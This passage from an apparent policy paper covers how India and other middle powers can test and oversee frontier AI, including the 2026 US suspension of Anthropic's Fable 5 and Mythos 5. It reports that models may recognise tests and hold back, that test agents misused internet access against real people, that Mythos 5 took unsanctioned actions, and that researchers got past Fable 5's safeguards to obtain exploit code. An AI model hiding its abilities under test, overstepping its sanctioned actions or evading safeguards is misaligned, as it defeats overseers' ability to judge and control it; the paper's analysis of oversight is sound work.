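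A model that recognises a test may hold back, which makes reassuring results much less reliable than alarming ones. If a model takes over a simulated network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the testers may have given it poor tools. Institutes can therefore use such tests to raise an alarm with some confidence, but should be slow to declare a model safe. The developer's internal records of the model's reasoning help because they can reveal whether it recognised the test.

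Testers can also make the exercise more realistic, so that a model is less likely to detect that it is being tested. But a more realistic test is harder to contain. The British institute gave its agents internet access for realism, and they used it against real people. A convincing imitation of the internet would be safer, but it is expensive to build, and a capable model might still detect that it was fake.

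### Findings without the power to act

None of the seven institutes in the table can order a developer to change or withdraw a model. The EU's AI Office can, but it has fewer people than the British institute who could tell when to do so. Its AI safety staff is less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff.

Developers often have their own reasons to fix the faults an institute finds, especially before release, when a fix takes little work and the public does not yet know about the fault. They have less reason when the fix would delay an important product or make it worse. An institute that cannot require a fix can then warn the public, if its agreement with the developer allows, but the developer decides what to do.

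The British government plans to add some legal duties around its institute by amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and reviews of serious incidents. Including near misses is useful because neither California nor the EU requires developers to report them. The plans Narayan announced did not include a power for the institute to demand a model.

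India could connect testing to powers its regulators already have. The institute might find that a model's safeguards fail in Marathi or that an update has made its decisions less reliable. The Reserve Bank could then tell lenders not to use that version for credit decisions until the developer fixed it, and the telecom regulator could do the same for network operators if its draft rules take effect.

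## Guaranteed access to foreign models, or models built at home

An Indian regulator can stop lenders in India from using an American model, but the US government can cut off everyone outside the United States. It did this in June 2026, for less than three weeks. Other governments can prepare for a repeat by negotiating agreements that guarantee access or by building their own models. Both options also have economic and military purposes, but this section considers how much they help a government monitor frontier AI and act on what it finds.

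### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter containing the order did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping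 US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. It was the first time the US government had used an export control directive against an AI company, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

Accounts of the reason for the order differ. Anthropic's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces it to Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. But Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* relays a report that the government acted after learning that a South Korean telecoms company, which it believed had ties to China, had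 access to Mythos. Both reasons may have played a part. Foreign governments could not repeat the Amazon test because the model was switched off.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). Mint reported that these partners were more than 100 companies and institutions, which could let their foreign employees use the model. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed restoring access for others, including Anthropic's partners abroad.

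Financial Express reported that Washington had kept its export restrictions on Mythos 5. That is probably legally incorrect, since Anthropic and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) both say that the Commerce Department removed them for both models. But removing the restrictions made little difference to an Indian agency that still had no access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

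### What a government loses with access

A government that loses access to a closed model can no longer test it, and its old results go out of date when the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers at the US Commerce Department tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic mentions no foreign institute doing the same in its post, so the earlier British findings may not have applied to the product that British users got back on 1 July.

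A government also loses a way to check its own systems. A model like Mythos 5 can search the software of a power grid or a tax office for weaknesses, so engineers can fix them before an attacker finds them. The June order covered cyber defenders at international partners, as Chatham House points out, but it would not have stopped someone who had stolen the model or had a rival model of similar strength.

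The settlement also gave the US government more insight into Anthropic's models than it had before. Anthropic promised it earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research. Anthropic hoped that this might become a template for global coordination, but its post contained no matching promise to any other government.

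### India's requests for Mythos

India had been asking for access since April, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The project let selected organisations use an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. The first 40 or so included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase but no Indian company. The Indian government sought "equitable" access, and unnamed officials said it did not want to favour some Indian companies over others, according to Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic saying that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide.

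In early June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of Indian organisations were among them, but Anthropic did not name them. The directive came a few days later and did not mention Mythos Preview, so these organisations could presumably keep using that older model.

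By November, CERT-In also had access. Singh, in *CERT-In Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, identifies its model as Mythos Preview, then seven months old. A senior official said the agency has kept its experiments small because it does not want to send large amounts of sensitive data to servers it does not control (The Indian Express, *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*).

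The caution is reasonable. A list of unrepaired weaknesses in India's power grid would be valuable to any intelligence service. The Financial Times had reported in June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. There is no evidence that Anthropic shares its customers' data with the agency, but CERT-In cannot check whether it does.

A private company may now have a newer version than CERT-In. Data Ingenious, an email provider in Jaipur, said on 21 November that it had gained access to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released twelve days earlier. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic grants organisations access through a verification programme whose tiers permit different uses. Data Ingenious did not say which tier it was in or what it had run. What it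 finds in its own code may make its customers safer, but the government will learn about the model only if the company chooses to tell it.

Under Glasswing, India sought a tool for checking its own software. CERT-In can learn something about the model by using it, for example by recording how many known flaws it finds. But neither Glasswing nor the verification programme appears to give the agency a right to see test results, examine the training process or receive the next version before release.

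### Leicht's case for importing

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that a middle power should not put its money into its own frontier model. He thinks it needs frontier AI but cannot build it. Without frontier AI, he argues, its companies would lose to better-equipped competitors, its officials would struggle with a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and its defenders would face attackers with stronger models.

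Developers need capital, energy, chips and skilled people, and enough revenue to pay for the next, larger model. Leicht thinks every country except the United States and China is behind on all of these. The most ambitious projects elsewhere aim to match the computing capacity that America had a year earlier, and America will have more by then. A new training method that needed far less computing power could change this. He considers it unlikely, because having a lot of computing power helps in the search for new methods, and the leading companies have already found several.

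He is even more worried about national champions that build adequate but weaker models. A government that has put hundreds of millions of dollars into one will be tempted to believe it is catching up, and to make ministries and companies use the champion's products. India could soon face this temptation, since it may ask critical sectors to prioritise Indian models.

Ordinary subscriptions do not solve the problem either, because young companies often change their prices and products. Leicht therefore wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with developers. These would supply the government directly and set guarantees for private customers. He distinguishes three dangers that the agreements should deal with:

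- A supplier raises prices or offers a weaker product. The importer needs to be able to switch.
- A supplier diverts scarce computing power to its own training runs or to customers at home. The importer can spread its demand over data centres in several countries.
- A supplier cuts the importer off. The importer can keep secure data centres for vital government work, and have a developer such as Mistral to fall back on, perhaps shared with allies.

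A government could use the same negotiations to improve its oversight. It could ask for the right to test every version before public services use it, and for notice of major updates. This would not require a new law, and a developer that wants a large government contract has a good reason to agree.

An agreement with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company has to obey the US government. Leicht calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility. The June order was less dramatic, since the United States was not trying to coerce India or Britain and reversed the decision within three weeks. But it still cut both countries off, over a security concern that had nothing to do with either. A lasting guarantee therefore needs the US government's signature as well as the company's.

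### A trusted corridor between India and the United States

Chaudhuri (2026), in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, proposes such an arrangement. Writing in May, less than four weeks before the directive, he predicted that access to the most capable models would eventually be subject to export controls. He expected treaty allies such as Japan, South Korea and Britain to get access first, since many already have procedures for receiving controlled technology. India is not a treaty ally, and getting American waivers for jet engines and drones took enormous diplomatic effort.

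Chaudhuri's "Trusted AI Corridor" would be a standing set of protocols between the American and Indian governments, with assurances that let American companies legally share their best models with Indian users, companies and officials. Washington's main worry would be that Chinese or Russian groups would use this access to distill the models. In return, American companies would keep their position in a huge market, where Microsoft and Google alone had invested over $30 billion in the previous eight months. Chaudhuri warns that if Indians can't get the best models, New Delhi will probably make it harder for these companies to sell there.

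He was right about export controls, but being an ally helped less than he expected. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the order made no exception for allies and that Downing Street had to lobby the White House for one. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Financial Express that India should ask for treatment as an ally or at least for a transparent framework. Either would be better than case-by-case decisions, but neither would have kept the models available in June. For oversight, the most valuable clause would let named government testers keep using a model while everyone else's access was suspended.

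A corridor could also make India a more timid regulator. Chaudhuri observes that regulation can be used as leverage and that any party can withhold access. India would find it harder to threaten to exclude a developer from its market if Indian banks and cyber agencies relied on that developer's goodwill. India could reduce this problem by asking for testing rights in the original deal, when the companies most want an agreement.

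### India's computing power and models

In March 2024, the cabinet approved a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees, then about $1.25 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission. The mission pays for the shared pool of processors, which start-ups and researchers can use at subsidised prices, and supports Indian companies that build models. One of them, Sarvam AI in Bengaluru, presented a model with 105 billion parameters at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government also started work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure after the June directive.

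A rough calculation shows how far the pool could go. Suppose that India used all 45,000 processors for a single training run of two months, with each performing 10^15 operations a second at 40 percent of full speed:

45,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than four times the estimate for GPT-4 but only a fifth of the estimate for Grok-3. In practice, India could not do it, because the processors are of several types, are in different companies' data centres and have other users.

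The financial gap is wider. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that training a leading model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. If he was right, the Mission's five-year budget would cover between an eighth and a quarter of the cost of training one model. Leicht's conclusion seems correct for India, at least if its budget stays close to the present level.

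A weaker Indian model could still help with oversight. Sarvam AI is based in India, so the government can impose duties on it before and during training. Officials could examine its training data and internal records, and learn what a well-run developer should be able to give a regulator on request. A domestic model also makes it easier to act against a foreign one. If a hospital has an adequate Indian alternative, a regulator can suspend a faulty American model without stopping the service.

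MeitY has a conflict of interest, though, because it both funds Indian models and oversees AI. Officials may not want to publish bad results about a model their own ministry paid for, so an independent tester matters as much for Indian models as for foreign ones.

### Joint development and Chatham House's four options

Several middle powers could share the cost. A 2025 blueprint from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes joint development of advanced models by countries whose AI sectors are advanced but behind those of the United States and China. Supporters of such projects often compare them to Airbus, which European countries created to compete with American aircraft makers.

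With enough money, the computing power is within reach. If the partners bought 100,000 chips of the kind that Mistral used for Large 4, a two-month run at 40 percent of full speed would give:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

This is slightly more than the estimate for Grok-3. At perhaps $50,000 a chip, including each chip's share of the building and network, the hardware would cost about $5 billion. Ten wealthy countries could afford that, but they would need years to agree and build, and would have to keep paying to stay near the frontier.

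Under joint development, the partners could decide together what to test during training and when to stop, which no import agreement can offer. The governments of frontier developers' home states potentially have this control now. The partners would first have to agree on who holds the trained parameters and whether one member can veto a release. Although they would know a great deal about their own model, they would still learn nothing new about what OpenAI or Anthropic was training.

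*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, sets out four ways to gain more control over AI, including joint development. The effects on oversight in the right-hand column are inferences.

| Option | What a country does | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Makes itself hard to replace in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | Gives it something to trade for access or test results, but no view of any model |
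| Align | Commits itself to one superpower in return for access, as the United Arab Emirates has with the United States | Gives access while relations are good, but makes it costly to publish awkward findings |
| Share | Pools money, computing power or bargaining power with other countries | Gives a full view of a jointly built model and more weight in demands on foreign developers |
| Hedge | Combines foreign and domestic suppliers, as Japan does | Gives several models to compare, and makes it easier to suspend one |

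Hedging would improve oversight the most in the near term, at moderate cost. But buying models from several suppliers adds no protection unless the country has staff who can run them and move a service from one to another.

### Substitutes at 60 to 70 percent of Mythos

India has already begun to hedge. Financial Express reported that S Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, told a conference that India could not wait for Glasswing. He said it had developed the ability to test critical code with other models that were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". IANS' *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) describes a CERT-In "war room" that was using these substitutes in July. But NDTV Profit's *Looking At Sandbox AI Model With 60-70% of Mythos Capabilities* quotes Krishnan on the same day saying that the government was still "looking to set up" such a sandbox.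 Perhaps some testing had begun but the permanent facility had not yet been set up. By November, CERT-In was also testing models that Aaj Tak's *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos, सरकारी पोर्टल को मिलेगी फुल सिक्योरिटी* described as 80 to 85 percent as capable as Mythos.

None of these accounts explains what the percentages measure, and the choice of measure makes a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 73 percent as many steps on average as Mythos Preview in the British institute's simulated attack on a company network. But Mythos Preview took over the whole network in some attempts, and Opus 4.6 never did. The second result would matter more to a defender who wants to know whether an attacker can take over the whole network.

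Suppose, generously, that a substitute finds 65 percent of the flaws that Mythos would find in a piece of government software. If Mythos would find 100, the substitute misses 35. Three different substitutes would together miss only about four (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 100) if each missed flaws at random, but they would probably miss many of the same difficult ones, so the number would be higher. An attacker with a Mythos-level model could exploit the missed flaws, and India's engineers would not know about them.

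The exercise is still well worth doing. Fixing 65 flaws makes a system much safer against attackers with ordinary tools, and weaker models can find many simple lapses like those behind the recent intrusions by AI agents.

### Open-weight models on Indian hardware

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to keep, because nobody can switch off a copy that is already running in India. A government can also run one on its own servers without sending sensitive code abroad, which removes CERT-In's main worry about Mythos. Financial Express reported that after the June directive, Indian companies increasingly considered the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which cost less to run and which they could adapt freely.

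Running such a model takes a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train one. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Mistral Large 4, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, and 16 would leave some room for working memory. India's pool of 45,000 processors could run hundreds of copies without much effect on its other users.

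Availability is less certain in the long run. Leicht notes that Chinese developers could stop publishing open models once other countries depend on them. India would keep the versions it had, but these would fall further behind each month. It could protect itself against sudden changes by storing and testing a copy of each major release as it comes out.

Many in India's security establishment also distrust Chinese models. Chaudhuri considers it close to reckless to let closed Chinese models work on vulnerabilities in Indian systems, given the disputed border. He reports that technical experts think open Chinese models can be engineered to be safe, but strategists generally dislike the idea. For testing alone, the experts have the better argument, because researchers can study a model in an isolated laboratory without connecting it to anything important. The strategists' concern is stronger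 where the model would write or repair code for a power grid. Mistral's models give India a non-Chinese alternative for some of this work.

### Where substitutes fall short

A substitute can give India a minimum estimate of what attackers can do. If GLM-5.2 can break into a simulated bank, anyone who downloads it may be able to do the same. But if it fails, India learns little about whether Mythos 5 would succeed.

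Behaviour also does not carry over from one model to another. In the British institute's tests of July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions and five other models took none. An Indian laboratory that had tested only those five would have had no warning that Mythos 5 might act this way, even if the five had been nearly as capable.

Safeguards are even harder to study from outside. Classifiers on Anthropic's servers provide part of Fable 5's protection, and when they block a request, the system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. An Indian tester who wants to know whether this works in Hindi has to send Hindi requests to Fable 5, because testing Qwen would not show it.

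India could still prepare for the next suspension by running the same tests on closed and open models while it has access to both. If an open model matched a closed one on a task, CERT-In could use the open model for that task during a suspension with some confidence, at least until the developer updated the closed model. Where the open model did worse, the agency would know which systems it could no longer check properly and should protect by other means, such as disconnecting them from the internet.

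## Acting jointly with other countries

OpenAI could ignore a questionnaire from India, Kenya or Norway without much risk. If twenty governments sent the same questionnaire, ignoring it would be riskier, and answering it would take no more work than answering a single government. Governments have begun to act jointly, mostly through shared test methods and political declarations.

### The case for acting together

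The greatest potential advantage of acting jointly is market size. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should open their combined markets only to developers that meet agreed safety requirements. These would include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent audits. A developer that might give up a single market, such as Kenya, to avoid an audit could hardly give up all of these countries.

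Institutes can also learn more from tests by sharing results. Mythos Preview finished the British institute's simulated company network in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If three institutes each made ten attempts and the model succeeded in nine of the thirty, the plausible range would narrow to about 15 to 49 percent. But they could combine their results only if they had all run the test the same way.

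Incident reports are more useful when countries pool them. If an AI agent enters one company's systems in Noida and another's in Lisbon, the intrusions look like two unrelated security lapses until someone compares the reports.

Joint action also protects governments that ask awkward questions. A developer can punish one demanding regulator by denying its country early access, but it would find it harder to punish twenty countries this way. The main drawback is that the governments have to agree first, and a close American ally may not want to risk its own access to help the others.

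None of the arrangements so far gives the participating governments a new power over developers:

| Arrangement | Participants | What it can require | India's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing from developers or members | Not a member |
| New Delhi commitments (February 2026) | Indian and foreign AI companies | Nothing; the pledges are voluntary | Host |
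| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 researchers; governments, companies and civil society | Nothing | UN member |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Governments must protect human rights from AI | Took no part in negotiations |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nothing | Not among the first signatories |
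| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six governments, ten companies and civil society groups at launch | Nothing; there are no sanctions | Not among the first signatories |

### The network of institutes

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and changed its mandate to match, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. The narrower focus on measurement may have made it easier for the United States to stay.

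The network completed its first guidance on good testing practice when its members met in Seoul in 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, how to get the best performance out of a model, what to log and how to make results comparable. These details can affect the results. In UK AISI's cyber tests, for instance, a lower token limit would have made the same models look less dangerous.

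Members have also published advice on questions that the guidance leaves open. France's institute recommends that testers with little money first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and run more thorough ones only if these show a problem. Canada's institute argues for publishing methods as fully as possible but withholding material such as datasets on biological weapons. An Indian institute could use all of this without joining the network, but it would have no say in the next version of the guidance.

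### Three joint tests

The network's members have published three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, was a trial run on a single open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

In the second, members tested whether safeguards work outside English. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model judged whether the answers were acceptable. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others, so testers can't rely on it alone.

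One of the languages was Telugu, which more than 80 million people speak, mostly in India. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has a chapter on Telugu, although India is not a member of the network. An Indian bank could learn something about testing a chatbot from that chapter, but the results are for two open models, so they do not show how well GPT-6 Astra's safeguards work in Telugu.

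The third test, published in July 2025, was on AI agents. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the test, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The aim was to find out how to test agents, so the results are a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

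The published participant lists for the second and third tests do not include the United States. The work went ahead without it, but the participants have no authority over the largest American developers, apart from the EU's powers under its AI Act. In November 2026, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues still counted only three published exercises (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Frontier models had changed greatly in the sixteen months since the last one.

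### Designing a test and running it

Adan and colleagues used published documents to work out what each of the ten members did in these tests. They distinguish design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, money and model access the test needs. An institute can have one without the other, but they argue that it needs both to test independently.

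The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya annotated data in the earlier work, then designed tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test. It also translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis, but the documents do not show it running a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", in which one party contributes labour or data to a project that others control. The label seems harsh for an institute whose staff wrote tasks and are credited as co-authors, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the record does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. But they are right that Kenya might have to ask Singapore or Britain to retest a model after an update.

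India would be in a stronger position if it joined, because it has its own pool of processors. It could offer to lead a test in several Indian languages and run the models itself. If it supplied only translations, it would help others test models in Hindi but still could not do so on its own.

### The New Delhi commitments

India's main contribution to joint action was the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which its IT minister announced at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The commitments contain two voluntary pledges. Companies would share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They would also work with governments to improve tests and datasets for under-represented languages and cultures.

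Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) names Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket as Indian participants, alongside global frontier companies. The participants can choose their own tools and evaluation methods, so two companies could keep the same pledge but produce results that cannot be compared.

The usage data could help a labour ministry, which otherwise has to guess which jobs people are giving to AI, but it would not show whether a model can attack a power grid. Neither pledge includes testing for dangerous abilities, access to unreleased models or incident reports. The language pledge is closer to what a safety institute needs, although it had apparently produced no Indian safety benchmark by October.

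### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 researchers from different disciplines and regions. It published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is meant to provide evidence, and governments use the Dialogue to discuss how to respond.

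The panel cannot demand evidence from a developer. When the panel published its first thematic brief in September, UN secretary-general António Guterres could only encourage experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it (*UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, Asianet Newsable, 2026). Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the Dialogue's session on safety, proposes linking the panel to the institutes' network (*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026). This would help both, since the panel has no laboratory and the network leaves out most of the world.

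The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only treaty among these arrangements. The council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must ensure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies' use of AI, but can choose how. The treaty required five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by council members.

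The Council of Europe's convention on AI does little for monitoring frontier AI, because it largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use. The United States signed it in 2024, but signing alone doesn't commit the country to carrying it out. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states outside the council helped negotiate the text, none of them from Africa or South Asia. India could still ask to join, but it had no say in the terms.

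### From Ottawa to the Paris Call

In June 2026, days after the US government suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. Some suggested that middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, could form a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One advocate who had recently visited California said people working on frontier models wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". But a policy adviser said "nothing would happen" if Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a pause in AI development. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* adds that Carney had reportedly agreed at the G7 summit that week that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

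No such authority exists yet, but Canada has joined several looser efforts. On 18 September its AI minister held a meeting of like-minded ministers. In October it renewed a partnership with Britain to work on common security standards, coordinate some tests and possibly exchange staff. The two countries will share sensitive information through Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). Close allies can share more than a large coalition could, but India is not a member of Five Eyes.

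The largest group formed around the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched at the UN on 21 September. It has three demands:

1. companies should accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks;
2. governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents; and
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

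*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 first signatories, two of them Finnish. The signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, India, Britain and France were missing at launch. PYMNTS reported that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October.

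Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. IAEA inspectors can measure nuclear material and have agreements that let them into a country's facilities, but the call for the new institution sets no capability threshold and gives nobody the right to enter an AI laboratory. Governments would have to negotiate both, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

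Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, objected that a global agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He is right about the EU, but a country that lacks similar laws or a market as large has fewer alternatives to negotiation.

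On 9 November France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and companies together online to agree the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish evaluation findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and keep them in a shared public repository. They also promised better early warning of serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first governments to sign. (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* adds Japan, whose leader attended but is not on that list.)

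Unlike the September call, the Paris Call was signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral themselves. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign it (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

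The companies also committed to safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. The wording does not specify which country's authorities count. A regulator in Ottawa could read it as a promise to answer its questions, while Anthropic could read it as a promise to obey American authorities. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, so the first evidence of compliance will be whether test results appear in the repository.

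### The call for red lines

More than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI to ban everywhere, with strong enforcement. Countries that disagree about most AI policy might still agree on a few prohibitions, such as never letting an AI system control the launch of nuclear weapons.

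Governments are almost certain to miss the deadline set in the red-lines call. A year after that call, the Call for Control asked UN members only to "explore" an institution that could respond to capability thresholds. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to establish red lines around the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, about six months after the deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French group that helped to organise the red-lines call, has criticised the Paris Call for lacking means of enforcement.

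### Leicht's critique

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that trying to influence frontier development from outside is a mistake. He addresses AI safety advocates in middle powers, but his argument also applies to their governments. In his view, no US administration will let other countries dictate its AI policy, and the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects. He also suspects that most of the people who matter in AI policy have never heard of the red-lines call.

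On one view, foreign regulation works best when few politicians are paying attention, because officials can then settle technical rules quietly and companies build their procedures around them before anyone objects. The EU's data protection law benefited from this, but AI is now too prominent for the same approach to work. If a European rule becomes a real burden, an American developer can ask Washington for help.

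Leicht also thinks these efforts do harm. A middle power has limited influence over the United States and would be using it for a benefit to the whole world. Safety advocates who ask for this look indifferent to their own country's interests, so governments stop listening to them on other subjects. The efforts also expose Americans who favour regulation to the charge of importing European ideas. Leicht would rather see middle powers prepare for AI-assisted crime and terrorism, protect their economies and develop serious national strategies. He allows that a country strengthened in this way could influence AI development later.

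Events since he wrote support much of this. The US government switched off two models worldwide without consulting its allies, then stayed out of both the September and November declarations. The proposed joint market condition is especially vulnerable to his argument, because it would provoke Washington directly and each country in the coalition could gain by making a separate deal.

Leicht's argument is weaker against sharing information. A government uses up little influence by sending three engineers to a joint test. Leicht doubts that the EU's transparency rules add much to California's SB 53, but California officials have no stated duty to pass developers' safety reports to the Indian or Canadian government. Reporting that looks redundant from the United States may be the only information another country gets. Sharing information also serves the national interest as he defines it, since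 a government preparing for AI-assisted attacks needs to know what the models can do.

### Market expectations and a treaty after a crisis

One reply to Leicht is that joint work can change developers' behaviour without binding the United States. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner, Hodes, who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments lead to shared assessments and similar standards, and customers then come to expect them. If banks in ten countries refused to buy a model without results from a test in the network's format, developers would have to run the test even though no law required it.

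Governments could speed this up through their own purchasing. Japan's procurement check sheets already require tests, and a ministry could add the network's methods to them. But there is no sign that buyers demand such results yet, and they have little reason to pay for tests of dangers outside their own business.

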